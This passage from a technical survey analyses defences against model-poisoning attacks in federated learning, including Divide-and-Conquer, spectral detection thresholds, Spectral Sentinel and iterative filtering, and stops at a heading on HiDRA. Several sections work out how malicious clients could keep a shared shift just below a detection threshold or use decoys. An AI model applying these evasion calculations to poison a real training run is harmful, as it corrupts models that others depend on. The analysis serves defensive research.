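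The gains on the easier tasks are small. In their abstract, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe DnC as 2.5 to 12 times more resilient than earlier rules, but the ratios of worst losses in the table are 6.0, 5.2, 1.9 and 1.3. In the introduction, they also give larger losses for earlier rules on Purchase and MNIST, 11.6 and 4.4 points, which are the worst losses of the coordinate-wise median. Adaptive federated averaging, an earlier rule that discards updates pointing in an unusual direction, lost only 3.4 and 2.5 points.

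These figures are all for the model that had the best validation accuracy during training, so they would not show a collapse in later rounds.

DnC also did well when the server drew only 10 of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round. The adaptive attack reduced accuracy by 3.4 points with AlexNet and 4.1 with VGG11, compared with 14.0 and 8.7 for the most damaging attack on the best earlier rule. Attacks on every rule were weaker in this setting, partly because some rounds include hardly any malicious clients. These results do not carry over to clients whose data differ greatly from one another. On the FEMNIST handwriting dataset, a fully informed attacker cut accuracy under DnC by up to 79.3 points.

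### Which malicious updates survived

To explain the results, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr recorded how many malicious updates DnC kept and how far those updates lay from the honest ones. They defined this distance as the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the squared length of the honest average. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, DnC effectively filtered out every attack except the adaptive one, whose updates it kept only because they were close to the honest average. On MNIST, DnC failed to filter out the Fang and Min-Sum updates, but they also hardly moved the average.

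LIE on MNIST was an exception. Some of its updates survived despite lying far from the honest average, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr suspect that LIE pushed in a direction that does little harm to that model. If so, an attacker who chose a better direction might do more harm over the same distance.

The measurement also does not directly test the separability lemma. The lemma compares the distance between the groups with the spread of the honest updates, whereas this experiment compared that distance with the length of the average honest update, so an update can look close by one measure and far by the other.

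### What the adaptive attack leaves out

The adaptive attack adjusts only one number, γ. It takes its direction from the same three candidates as the other attacks, and none of these candidates depends on how DnC works. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr leave the search for the best direction to future work.

A better direction could make a large difference, because honest updates vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose their variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along every other, and 20% of clients are malicious. The attackers can send the honest average along the first axis and a shift of 22 along the second. The variance along the second axis is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.16 × 22² ≈ 78, which is still below the 80 that honest clients produce along the first. The top direction is therefore still the first axis, where the malicious updates score almost zero. DnC discards a quarter of the honest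 clients and keeps all the malicious ones, so the result is off by 5.5 along the second axis, where honest updates have a standard deviation of 1. *SpectralKrum* (2025) similarly notes that when a variant of DnC projects updates into a subspace, an attacker who knows the subspace can place its update inside it.

The malicious clients also did not need to send identical updates. One could send a distant update to set the top direction while the others shifted the average at right angles to it, much like the trick Lai and colleagues describe. An attacker might do better by letting the defence remove a few clients so that the rest could shift the average farther, or by planning over many rounds instead of maximising the shift in each one.

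The 6.1-point loss on CIFAR-10 is therefore a lower limit on the loss a well-informed attacker could cause. The experiments give good evidence that DnC resists attackers who push all their clients the same way in one of a few obvious directions, but much less evidence about attackers who design their updates around the top direction.

### Later tests by other groups

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 17 defences and 15 attacks. Eight of the attacks were model poisoning, including LIE, Fang, Min-Max and Min-Sum. The table gives the average accuracy under those eight attacks when clients had similar data. FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own small, clean dataset.

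| Task and local training | Plain average | Median | Multi-Krum | FLTrust | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step per round | 71.2% | 91.9% | 70.3% | 95.4% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, several passes per round | 75.1% | 85.9% | 65.5% | 93.3% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one step per round | 57.4% | 71.4% | 67.1% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, several passes per round | 63.5% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 72.7% | 76.5% |

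DnC matched or beat FLTrust without needing clean data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.2%, about the same as the 74.7% the defences averaged with no attack.

In another test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48%, and DnC's average accuracy fell by only about 1%. This is surprising, because two tight groups of nearly equal size have nearly equal scores. The drop was probably small because the attacks were easy to detect. The model-poisoning attacks were random noise, reversed gradients and the Fang attack, none of which is adapted to DnC.

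Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, compared DnC with their own defence, CRAFT, which gives less weight to clients whose updates respond unusually to data compression. They used 25 clients with similar data, 9 of them malicious, and tested six attacks on each of three datasets. CRAFT had the highest accuracy in 7 of the 18 combinations and came within 1.7 points of the best rule in the rest. DnC was its strongest rival in several cases, especially on Purchase, where CRAFT never came first. Shome and Eiers object mainly that DnC, unlike CRAFT, requires the number of malicious clients or a reliable upper limit on it.

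Good scores against LIE and Fang are weaker evidence for a defence than they seem, because these attacks are sometimes too mild to need one. *PoCQ* (2026) reports a test in which 4 of 20 clients were malicious and clients held dissimilar data. The test did not include DnC. Plain averaging got the highest accuracy of all seven methods under both attacks, because occasionally rejecting an honest update reduced accuracy more than the attacks did. Shome and Eiers also found plain averaging competitive under LIE, even with 36% of clients malicious.

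Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable result in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*. They simulated 30 clients with dissimilar data, up to 40% of them malicious, and gave DnC the number of malicious clients. Under inner-product manipulation, DnC's accuracy dropped sharply on all three datasets, and it could do worse than the median or trimmed mean.

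In that attack, every malicious client sends −κa, the honest average reversed and multiplied by a number κ. The plain average then becomes (1 − ε − εκ)a, which points opposite to a once κ exceeds (1 − ε)/ε. This threshold is 4 when 20% of clients are malicious but only 1.5 when 40% are. At 40%, the malicious updates need to be only about 2.5 times the length of a away from the honest average. When honest updates vary widely, a can be short compared with their spread, so malicious updates that reverse the average may still be too close to the honest ones to detect. That would explain the poor result, but Yue and colleagues did not test this.

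Measurements of DnC's running time differ widely. Zhang and colleagues found that DnC took 735 times as long as plain averaging on a small digit-recognition network, while Krum and several other robust rules took 15 to 53 times as long. Yue and colleagues found that DnC took 0.19 seconds and Krum 0.13 seconds on images of clothing, and that DnC took 0.40 seconds and Krum 0.30 seconds on CIFAR-10 with a larger network. Plain averaging is so fast that even a large multiple of its time can be a fraction of a second.

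## When parameters far outnumber clients

The calculations so far have mostly treated the variance of honest updates as a known σ² in every direction. A real server has to estimate this variance, often from a single round with perhaps 50 updates and millions of coordinates. Most of the variance it measures along the top direction can then be sampling noise.

### What noise alone produces

DnC's CIFAR-10 setting has 50 clients and 10,000 sampled coordinates. Suppose that nobody attacks and that every coordinate of every update is independent noise with variance σ². The true variance is then σ² in every direction, and each update lies about 100σ from the true average. But after the server subtracts their mean, the 50 updates span only 49 directions. All the measured variance, about 9,800σ², lies in those 49 directions, at an average of 200σ² each, and the measured variance in the other 9,951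 directions is exactly zero.

The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how the eigenvalues spread around that average. As the number of clients n and the number of coordinates d grow in a fixed ratio c = d/n, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the range between

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √c)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √c)²,

and the density at a point x in that range is

√((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πcσ²x).

When c is greater than 1, a fraction 1 − 1/c of the eigenvalues are zero. Here c is 200, so the nonzero eigenvalues run from about 173σ² to 229σ². If a server is calibrated for a top eigenvalue near σ², the actual one would be about 229 times as large even if every client is honest.

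The bound b ≤ √(ελ/(1 − ε)) still holds, but it becomes much less useful. With λ = 229σ² and ε = 0.2, it guarantees only that the bias is below 7.6σ, compared with 0.5σ for λ = σ².

### How large a shift stands out

Now suppose the true variance is σ² in every direction except one, where an attack has added θ. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found that a small θ has no effect on where the top eigenvalue settles. It stays at the noise edge until θ exceeds

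σ²√(d/n),

and only then separates from the rest, at (σ² + θ)(1 + (d/n)σ²/θ). Their proof covers complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and they conjectured the same threshold for real data. Feldman (2021), in *Spiked Singular Values and Vectors under Extreme Aspect Ratios*, proved it for matrices with one side far longer than the other, which is the federated case.

With 50 clients and 10,000 coordinates, the threshold is 14.1σ². If 20% of clients are malicious and their updates carry the same noise as honest ones, a distance D between the two groups' averages adds 0.16D² to the variance along the direction separating them. The attack therefore stands out only when D exceeds about 9.4σ, at which point it biases the average of all updates by 1.9σ.

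A shift of 9.4σ is small compared with the 100σ of noise in each update, and the server can detect it only because the malicious updates share it. The dot product of two independent noise vectors is typically within about 100σ² of zero, and the shared shift adds 88σ² to the dot product of each pair of malicious updates. That is too little to expose any one pair, but ten malicious clients form 45 pairs, and the top eigenvalue combines their contributions.

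The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, with 20% of clients malicious.

| Clients | Coordinates | Top eigenvalue from noise | Distance needed to stand out | Bias at that distance | Typical length of honest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 229σ² | 9.4σ | 1.9σ | 100σ |
| 50 | 1 million | 20,300σ² | 30σ | 5.9σ | 1,000σ |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1,060σ² | 14σ | 2.8σ | 1,000σ |
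| 50 | 1 billion | 20 million σ² | 167σ | 33σ | 31,600σ |

Sampling coordinates makes detection harder. If an attack is spread evenly over a million coordinates, a sample of 10,000 captures only a tenth of its distance. The attack can then reach a distance of 94σ before it stands out in the sample, compared with 30σ if the server used every coordinate.

Just above the threshold, doubling the added variance from 14σ² to 28σ² raises the top eigenvalue only from 229σ² to 236σ². The clients' projections improve much faster. Feldman proved that their squared cosine with the true pattern of malicious and honest clients approaches 1 − 1/τ⁴, where τ is the attack's distance divided by the threshold distance. The limit is 0.80 for an attack at 14σ and 0.94 at 19σ, where the scores separate the two groups almost completely.

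The top direction is a poor estimate of the attack's direction, and the two become uncorrelated as d/n grows. In this example they are still about 63 degrees apart at 19σ. Deleting the top direction from the average would therefore leave most of the shift in place, but a server can still use that direction to decide which clients to remove.

### Staying below the threshold

If ten malicious clients add ordinary-looking noise to a common shift of 9σ, the top direction is nearly unrelated to the shift. DnC then removes ten clients roughly at random, on average two malicious and eight honest, and the average of the remaining updates is still off by 1.8σ in the attackers' direction. Sampling noise gives the average of honest updates a larger total error, about 16σ, but the direction of that error changes each round. Along the attackers' direction it is only about 0.16σ, too small to mask a shift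 repeated every round.

Attackers can shift their updates farther by sending identical ones with no noise. The 40 honest updates then produce a top eigenvalue of about 226σ², in directions that hardly overlap with the shift. The shift has to contribute about 212σ² before the top direction turns towards it, which requires a distance of about 36σ. Just below that distance, the malicious clients score close to zero. DnC keeps all ten and discards ten honest clients, which moves the result 9σ in the attackers' direction. Under plain averaging the bias would be 7.3σ, almost the most that the bound allows.

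By this estimate, the LIE attack, at about 25σ, would get past DnC, but DnC filtered it out when Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested it on CIFAR-10. Either real gradients differ from this model or their version of the attack used a larger perturbation.

Identical updates are also easy to catch by other means, because the distance between any two of them is zero, while honest updates lie about 141σ apart. If the attackers add noise to hide this, the distance at which they stand out falls back towards 9.4σ.

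### The real spectrum of gradients

All these figures assume independent noise of equal variance in every coordinate. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) showed that similar thresholds exist for a much wider class of noise, but the threshold values depend on the noise spectrum.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, measured that spectrum for small networks. They froze each network, computed gradients on thousands of random batches of training data, and examined how the gradients varied. The eigenvalues followed a power law, with the k-th largest roughly equal to λ₁/kˢ. The exponent s was about 1.3 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and about 0.87 for a fully connected network on MNIST. A few of the largest eigenvalues often exceeded this pattern,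 and their number was usually one less than the number of classes in the data.

LeNet has 62,006 parameters on CIFAR-10, so under equal noise each direction would hold 1/62,006 of the variance. With s = 1.3, the top direction holds about a quarter. If a fifth of the clients send identical updates at right angles to that direction, their shift becomes the top direction only when they lie about 1.1 times as far from the honest average as a typical honest update does. Under equal noise, they would stand out at 0.36 times that distance. The batches all came from the same dataset, so the variance is concentrated even when clients hold similar data.

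The noise in individual coordinates is less of a problem. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, the batch-to-batch noise was consistent with a bell curve in about two thirds of the parameters and did not follow a power law in any of them. The absence of power laws matters because *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) notes that samples with sufficiently heavy tails follow a different limiting law. The main problem here seems to be that the variance is concentrated in a few directions.

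There is less evidence for large language models. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) computed a separate gradient for each text sequence in GPT-2-sized models. They found that the concentration changed with the architecture, for instance when they altered which words the model could attend to. The details also varied between weight matrices. A server therefore can't measure the noise spectrum of one model and reuse it for another.

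### Spectral Sentinel

Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, proposes using the Marchenko-Pastur law itself as the test for an attack. The server compares the whole set of eigenvalues with the law and looks for clients to remove only when the two disagree. Each round has five steps:

1. Stack the updates as the rows of a matrix and, for large models, compress it with Frequent Directions, a method that summarises a matrix in k rows.
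2. Compute the eigenvalues of the resulting covariance matrix and fit a Marchenko-Pastur curve to them.
3. Measure the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic).
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie beyond the upper edge by more than a set margin.
5. If the gap exceeds a threshold, or the count exceeds f, identify and remove the suspected clients. Average the rest.

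Comparing the whole spectrum is better for detecting identical updates than looking only at the top direction. Ten identical updates contribute one direction instead of ten, so nine eigenvalues drop to zero, which the comparison can reveal. But if the malicious updates carry realistic noise, a shared shift moves only one eigenvalue out of about 50 and changes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic by about 0.02.

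The counting rule is ambiguous because Mishra uses f for both the number and the fraction of malicious clients. If f is the number, the rule cannot detect them on its own, because it requires more than f eigenvalues past the honest edge and f malicious updates can push at most f past it. If f is the fraction, one eigenvalue past the edge is enough, but an honest round can easily produce one because the algorithm does not subtract the mean, so the average gradient counts as variation. In the example with 50 clients and 10,000 coordinates, an honest average longer than about 3.8σ would push an eigenvalue past the edge.

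The formula for the edge also uses n/d, but the correct ratio for this covariance matrix is d/n. Applied as written, the formula puts the edge at 1.15σ² in the same example, far below every nonzero eigenvalue. The fitting step may correct this in practice.

#### Do honest clients follow the law?

Mishra claims that honest updates follow the Marchenko-Pastur law even when clients hold very different data, provided the variance of each coordinate is bounded, but that condition is not enough. Suppose each honest client draws one random number with variance σ² and sends an update with that number in every coordinate. Every coordinate satisfies the condition, but all the updates lie on one line, so the covariance matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue.

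The law also fails if updates differ much in length. Yaskov (2015), in *The necessary and sufficient conditions in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, proved that even when the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the law holds only if the vectors' squared lengths are nearly equal. With 10,000 coordinates, independent updates are nearly orthogonal, so each eigenvalue is close to one client's squared length divided by the number of clients. If one honest client's update is 20% longer than the others, it produces an eigenvalue of about 290σ², well beyond the edge at 229σ². Honest clients could easily differ this much, for instance because those with more data take more training steps.

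The server could rescale all updates to the same length, or use a version of the Marchenko-Pastur law that allows for different lengths, such as the one in *Radial Marchenko-Pastur laws* (Xie, 2026). Neither would correct for unequal or correlated coordinates. According to *Marchenko-Pastur law with relaxed independence conditions* (2019), these lead to an "anisotropic" law, whose shape depends on the true covariance, which the server doesn't know. *Three-Pronged Spectral Control for Federated Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning* (2026) also found that the updates of 20 clients with dissimilar image data had a spectrum with a long tail of client-specific directions. A mismatch with the Marchenko-Pastur curve can therefore come from ordinary differences between honest clients.

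#### The claimed limit of detection

Mishra also claims that the method can detect any attack that shifts the mean, which contradicts the threshold Feldman proved. A further theorem sets the detection limit at σ²f² = 0.25, where f is the fraction of clients that are malicious. Above this limit, supposedly, no algorithm that uses only gradients can reliably distinguish attacks from honest variation.

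This limit cannot be right as stated, because it depends on the units. Multiplying the training loss by ten makes every gradient ten times as long and σ² a hundred times as large, but attacks remain just as easy to detect. The formula also omits the number of clients, the number of parameters and the size of the attack.

Mishra then reports that, beyond the limit, adding privacy noise to the updates restores detection to 82.5%. If every client adds the same kind of noise, the server could have added it itself, so the noise can't enable detection that was impossible without it. If only honest clients add noise, its absence may expose the attackers, but they could easily add some too.

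#### The experiments

The main comparison tested 12 aggregation rules against 12 attacks. It used the FEMNIST handwriting data, a network with 25 million parameters, and 50 clients, 40% of them malicious. Spectral Sentinel averaged 78.4% accuracy, while the other rules averaged between 48.4% and 63.4%. Mishra reports that Spectral Sentinel came first under all 12 attacks.

| Rule | Average accuracy over 12 attacks |
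|---|---|
| Spectral Sentinel | 78.4% |
| FLTrust, FLAME, CRFL, ByzShield | 63.4% each |
| Geometric median | 60.1% |
| Krum, trimmed mean, Bulyan++, SignGuard | 58.4% each |
| Plain average, median | 48.4% each |

The ties are hard to explain. Four rules that work in different ways have the same average score to a tenth of a point, as do four others, and the median does no better than plain averaging, which it was meant to improve on. The comparison also leaves out DnC and every other spectral defence, so even if the results are correct, they don't show that the Marchenko-Pastur test improves on scoring clients along the top direction.

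The savings from compression are also doubtful. The three main experiments had 32 to 64 clients, while the compressed matrix kept 256 or 512 rows, so there was nothing to compress. The server could have computed the same nonzero eigenvalues from a small table of inner products between the clients' updates. Mishra compares 260 megabytes for the compressed method with 8.1 gigabytes for the full covariance matrix of a 22-million-parameter model, but that matrix would need nearly two million gigabytes. Random projection, which Lee and colleagues use in their RandEigen defence, shortens each update instead of reducing the number of rows.

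Mishra reports detection rates of 96% to 98% as the share of malicious clients rises from 10% to 49%, with a false-positive rate of 2.0% each time. Against an attack calibrated to the detection threshold, accuracy was 78.1%, but the defence also clipped the gradients in that test, so the result doesn't show how well the spectral test works alone. When malicious clients coordinated low-rank changes to chosen parts of a transformer, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. A common shift is the simplest coordinated attack, and the threshold calculation suggests that attackers could do even better by keeping the shift small.

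## Repeated filtering and its bound on the error

Divide-and-Conquer scores clients along one direction per pass, and a few malicious clients can control that direction. Filtering recomputes the top direction after every removal and stops only when no direction has more variance than honest clients would plausibly produce.

### How decoys mislead a single pass

Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious, and the honest updates average zero with a variance of 1 in every direction. Four malicious clients act as decoys. Two send 20 along the second axis and two send −20, so their updates cancel in the average. The other sixteen send 6 along the first axis, which moves the plain average by 0.96.

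The variance is 5.6 along the first axis and 16.8 along the second, so the top direction is the second axis, where the sixteen malicious clients that are not decoys score zero. A server that removes the 20 highest scores loses the four decoys and sixteen honest clients. The remaining malicious clients make up a fifth of the clients left, and the bias rises to 1.2.

Once the decoys are gone, the first axis has the most variance, and a second pass would expose the other sixteen. Lee and colleagues explain that the top direction is recomputed in every pass because attackers can spread out over several perpendicular directions.

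### The filtering loop

The server chooses a threshold ξ, the largest variance it will accept in any direction, and gives each of the n clients a weight of 1/n. It then repeats four steps.

1. Compute the weighted average μ of the updates, and the top eigenvalue λ and top direction v of their weighted covariance.
2. If λ ≤ ξ, stop and return μ.
3. Otherwise, give each client the outlier score τᵢ = ⟨xᵢ − μ, v⟩².
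4. Multiply each client's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τₘₐₓ, where τₘₐₓ is the highest score, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this version. Each pass sets the weight of the highest-scoring client to zero, so the loop must end.

With ξ = 4.5, the decoy example takes three passes.

| Pass | Top eigenvalue | Bias of the current average | What happens |
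|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.8 | 0.96 | The four decoys lose all their weight |
| 2 | 5.8 | 1.0 | The other sixteen lose all their weight |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.09 | The server stops |

The honest clients lose about 8% of their weight, nearly all of it in the second pass. Those on the side opposite the attackers lose the most, and this uneven loss leaves the small bias of 0.09.

Filtering can't avoid penalising honest clients, but it can make sure that malicious ones lose more. The weighted average of the scores is λ. Honest clients contribute at most (1 − ε)σ² to it through their own spread, and at most ελ because the attack has pulled the overall average away from theirs. They therefore account for less than half of the total whenever

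λ > 2(1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε),

which is 2.7σ² when 20% of clients are malicious. Each pass removes weight in proportion to these contributions, so above that level malicious clients lose more weight in total than honest ones. Later passes need a slightly higher level, about 3.6σ², because the honest clients that keep their weight may be the more spread-out ones. When there are many more clients than parameters, the threshold in Zhu and colleagues' theorem is close to 2(1 − ε)σ²/(1 − 2ε)², or 4.4σ².

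### Stability and the size of the remaining error

The proof that filtering works needs honest updates to stay well behaved after the loss of some of their number. The standard condition is called stability. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, define a set of points as (ε, δ)-stable, with respect to a mean μ and a variance σ², if the following holds for every subset that keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of the points:

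- the average of the subset is within σδ of μ, and
- the subset's variance around μ, in every direction, is within σ²δ²/ε of σ².

If the only assumption is that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, δ is of order √ε. If the updates follow a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, δ falls to order ε√log(1/ε). For ε = 0.05, √ε is 0.22 and ε√log(1/ε) is 0.09.

When the loop stops, its output can still differ from the honest average for two reasons. First, some malicious clients may have kept their weight, but the final top eigenvalue is at most ξ, so by the inequality between bias and variance they shift the average by at most √(εξ/(1 − ε)). Second, the filter may have removed some honest weight, but no more than the malicious weight it removed, and stability limits how far this loss can move the honest average.

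For ε = 0.2 and ξ = √20σ², the first part of the bias is at most 1.06σ. Honest clients lose at most a quarter of their weight, which moves their average by at most 0.58σ, so the total bias is at most about 1.6σ. In general, both parts are of order σ√ε, which is the best possible order when only the variance is bounded. Neither part depends on the number of parameters d.

The error bound can still depend on the number of parameters d, either through σ or through a separate term. If σ² is the true variance of the distribution behind the honest updates, their average differs from the true mean even without an attack. The bound that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove therefore includes a separate term for sampling noise, of order σ√(d/n) up to a logarithmic factor when every direction has equal variance. For 50 clients and 10,000 parameters, √(d/n) is about 14, while √ε is 0.45. If σ² is instead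 the variance measured among a round's honest updates, the bias bound needs no extra term, but σ can be about 15 times its true value in this example.

The sampling term depends on the total variance over all directions, so it is smaller when a few directions hold most of the variance. For LeNet, whose top direction holds about a quarter of the total, the relevant number of dimensions is about four rather than 62,006.

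Zhu and colleagues also analyse how a bounded error in each round affects the trained model. If the training loss is bowl-shaped, with a curvature of at least c in every direction, the model ends up within 2Δ/c of the best one, where Δ limits the error in the aggregated gradient. Each round's progress shrinks earlier errors, so they do not accumulate without limit. For neural networks, whose losses are not bowl-shaped, the theorem guarantees only that the length of the true gradient falls to about Δ in at least one round. After that, an attack within the bound could be large enough to cancel the remaining gradient and stall training.

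### Other ways to lower the weights

The server can also remove whole updates at random instead of lowering their weights. Diakonikolas and Kane describe two ways to do this. In independent removal, the server drops each client i with probability τᵢ/τₘₐₓ. In randomised thresholding, it draws one number between 0 and τₘₐₓ and drops every client whose score is at least that high. Both methods give an honest client with a score of 4 a 1% chance of removal in the first pass of the decoy example, where the decoys score 400.

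Randomised filtering removes at least as many malicious clients as honest ones on average, but an unlucky draw can remove too many honest clients. The general proof gives only a two-thirds chance of avoiding this, although removing clients independently does much better when there are many of them. Lowering clients' weights instead of removing them at random avoids this risk, but it may need as many passes as there are malicious clients, because each pass may reduce only one weight to zero. On real data with planted outliers, randomised filtering usually finished within a few passes.

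The score here uses the squared length of the projection, while the version of randomised filtering that Lee and colleagues give as their baseline uses the length itself. In the first pass of the decoy example, filtering by squared length removes the four decoys and an average of 0.2 honest clients. Filtering by length would remove about three honest clients on average if the honest updates follow a bell curve.

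No-Regret, named after a technique from online learning, starts by discarding updates that lie very far from more than a fraction 2ε of the others. It then lowers each client's weight in small steps proportional to that client's score, instead of cutting the weight of the highest-scoring client to zero. After each step it moves to the closest set of weights in which no client has more than 1/((1 − ε)n), which stops any client from gaining much influence as others lose theirs. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for No-Regret holds only while fewer than a third of clients are malicious, compared with half for filtering.

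Sum-of-squares methods search for n points that match the received updates for (1 − ε)n of the clients and have a variance of at most 9σ² in every direction. Checking every possible subset would take far too long, so they solve a relaxed version of the problem by convex optimisation.

Choudhary and colleagues compare the running times, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the results for 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 1,000 coordinates.

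| Rule | Running time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | nd | 10⁵ |
| Filtering | εnd³ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| No-Regret | (n + d³)d | 10¹² |
| Sum-of-squares | polynomial in n and d | – |

The d³ comes from finding the top eigenvector of a d × d matrix. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 coordinates, and filtering must repeat this computation in every pass.

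A server with few clients can avoid that matrix by using inner products between the updates, which takes about n²d operations. For 100 clients and the digit-reading network with 1.66 million parameters, this is roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, compared with 5 × 10¹⁸ for d³. Zhu and colleagues also point to theoretical methods that would reduce filtering and No-Regret to about nd operations.

### Where to set the threshold

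Implementations have used ξ = √20σ², about 4.5 times the honest variance, while the theoretical analyses suggest 9σ². In the decoy example with ξ = 9, the server removes the decoys in the first pass, finds a top eigenvalue of 5.8 in the second and stops. All sixteen remaining attackers keep their weight, and the bias is 1.0 instead of 0.09.

Attackers who know ξ can choose updates that make the variance just reach ξ. If 20% of clients send identical updates, the variance formula gives the following limits.

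| Threshold ξ | Distance from the honest average | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| σ² | 1.1σ | 0.22σ |
| √20σ² | 4.8σ | 0.96σ |
| 9σ² | 7.2σ | 1.43σ |

A threshold close to σ² would restrict attackers the most, but the filter would remove honest clients whenever the updates in a round varied slightly more than expected. It would also lose the guarantee that malicious clients are penalised more than honest ones, which requires a threshold of about 3.6σ² at ε = 0.2. Choudhary and colleagues point out that about 27% of the values on a bell curve lie between one and two standard deviations from the mean. A filter strict enough to remove them would distort the average even without an attack.

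The server also needs a value for σ². Sampling noise inflates the top eigenvalue, so the server must estimate σ² from clean updates in batches of the same size.

That estimate can go out of date as training proceeds. If the honest variance falls to a quarter of its original value while ξ stays fixed, a threshold that began at √20σ² becomes 18 times the current variance. The attackers' maximum bias then rises from 0.96 to 2.1 honest standard deviations. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that essentially the same filtering algorithm and proof work when σ² is unknown, but the federated versions that Choudhary and colleagues describe fix the threshold in advance.

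### Filtering in blocks of 1,000 coordinates

Zhu and colleagues found that processing the covariance of a whole model took too much computation, so they split each layer into blocks of 1,000 coordinates, ran the filter on each block separately and joined the results. A client can therefore lose its weight in one block and keep it in another.

Their main experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, who trained a small convolutional network on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). Each client held a random portion of the data, so the clients' data were similar. The six attacks were three backdoor attacks, the Fang attacks on Krum and the trimmed mean, and inner-product manipulation. Filtering and No-Regret performed well under all six, while every earlier rule failed under at least one. For example, Krum did badly under the attack designed for it, and the median failed under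 one of the backdoor attacks.

In a separate test on MNIST, both methods still worked with 40% of clients malicious. No-Regret broke down at 50%, where no rule can offer a guarantee. Its success at 40% exceeds the one-third limit in its proof, which may mean that the limit is lower than necessary or that the attack was far from the worst possible.

Two other methods with good theoretical properties did less well. One averages the updates in random groups, called buckets, and then filters the averages. This removes a logarithmic factor from the error bound, but a single malicious client can contaminate a bucket. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, the theorem requires roughly 43 buckets, and the attackers could contaminate up to 20 of them. Zhu and colleagues suspect that bucketing did worse because it tolerates fewer malicious clients.

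The other method trains a pair of neural networks to find a limited-variance distribution that resembles the received updates. It usually ran faster than filtering but was sensitive to its settings. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 1,000 clients. At that scale, an earlier rule, Bulyan with Krum, would have taken about 200 hours per round.

These results show that filtering can stop a range of standard attacks without a different defence for each. They are weaker evidence about attackers who know the threshold, because none of the six attacks places its updates just below ξ. The server also used the same variance limit for every block, 10⁻⁵ in most tests, which gives attackers extra room in blocks where honest clients vary less.

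Splitting the model also weakens the guarantee. If attackers can cause a bias of up to B in each of K blocks, the total can reach B√K, because the blocks are perpendicular to one another. A network with 1.66 million parameters has about 1,660 blocks, so the total can be 41 times the bias in one block. For a billion parameters, the factor is 1,000. Zhu and colleagues mention a √K penalty in the number of samples but do not analyse it. The HiDRA attack exploits this weakness.

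With only 100 clients, the method could have avoided blocks by working from inner products between client updates. Filtering the whole model at once would remove the factor of √K but increase the noise in the top eigenvalue.

### When most clients are malicious

Filtering can't work if malicious clients are in the majority, but the server can use a small amount of trusted data to tell which group is honest, an approach called semi-verified mean estimation. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses trusted data only in the directions where the clients' updates differ most.

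The server holds a few clean examples and computes its own gradient from them. It also chooses a number of directions p and a variance threshold. If at least p directions exceed the threshold, it scores the clients along the top p directions together, after dividing each projection by the standard deviation in that direction. It removes clients at random according to these scores and repeats until fewer than p directions exceed the threshold. The final estimate combines two sources:

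(estimate) = (clean gradient within the top p directions) + (average of the remaining clients in all other directions).

Neither the clean gradient nor the client average would be good enough alone. With N clean examples, the clean gradient has a squared error of σ²/N in each direction, where σ² is now the variance of single-example gradients. For 50 examples and 100 parameters, the total is 2σ² over all 100 directions but only 0.1σ² over five. The client average is usable in the other 95 directions because the variance there is low. The inequality between bias and variance holds for any ε below one, so even when 80% of the remaining clients are malicious, they can shift the average by at most twice the standard deviation in those directions.

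Liu and colleagues prove that the error need not grow with the number of parameters, d, and that no method can improve on their bound by more than a constant factor. The proof assumes that clients and server draw data from the same distribution and that attackers can't see the clean examples. It also requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to d/α, where α is the fraction of clients that are honest. With a million parameters and 20% of clients honest, that would mean millions of clients.

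The experiments compared the method with two earlier rules that also use clean data. They used 500 clients, of which either 80% or 20% were malicious, and 50 clean examples. On a simulated regression task with 80% malicious clients, the method matched the earlier rules when there were 20 parameters and did clearly better when there were 100. On MNIST, with a network of about 25,000 parameters, it generally beat them, but only slightly when 20% of clients were malicious.

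The theorem requires p to exceed 8/α, which is 40 when 20% of clients are honest, but the regression tests used p = 5, so it doesn't cover them. The attacks were also simple. Malicious clients sent either random noise or their true gradient with the sign reversed, and none tried to keep a shift just below the variance threshold. Liu and colleagues left out ordinary filtering because it uses no clean data, so the results don't show whether the trusted examples help when attackers are a minority and filtering would work without the examples.

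## HiDRA and RandEigen: an attack on filtering and the reply to it

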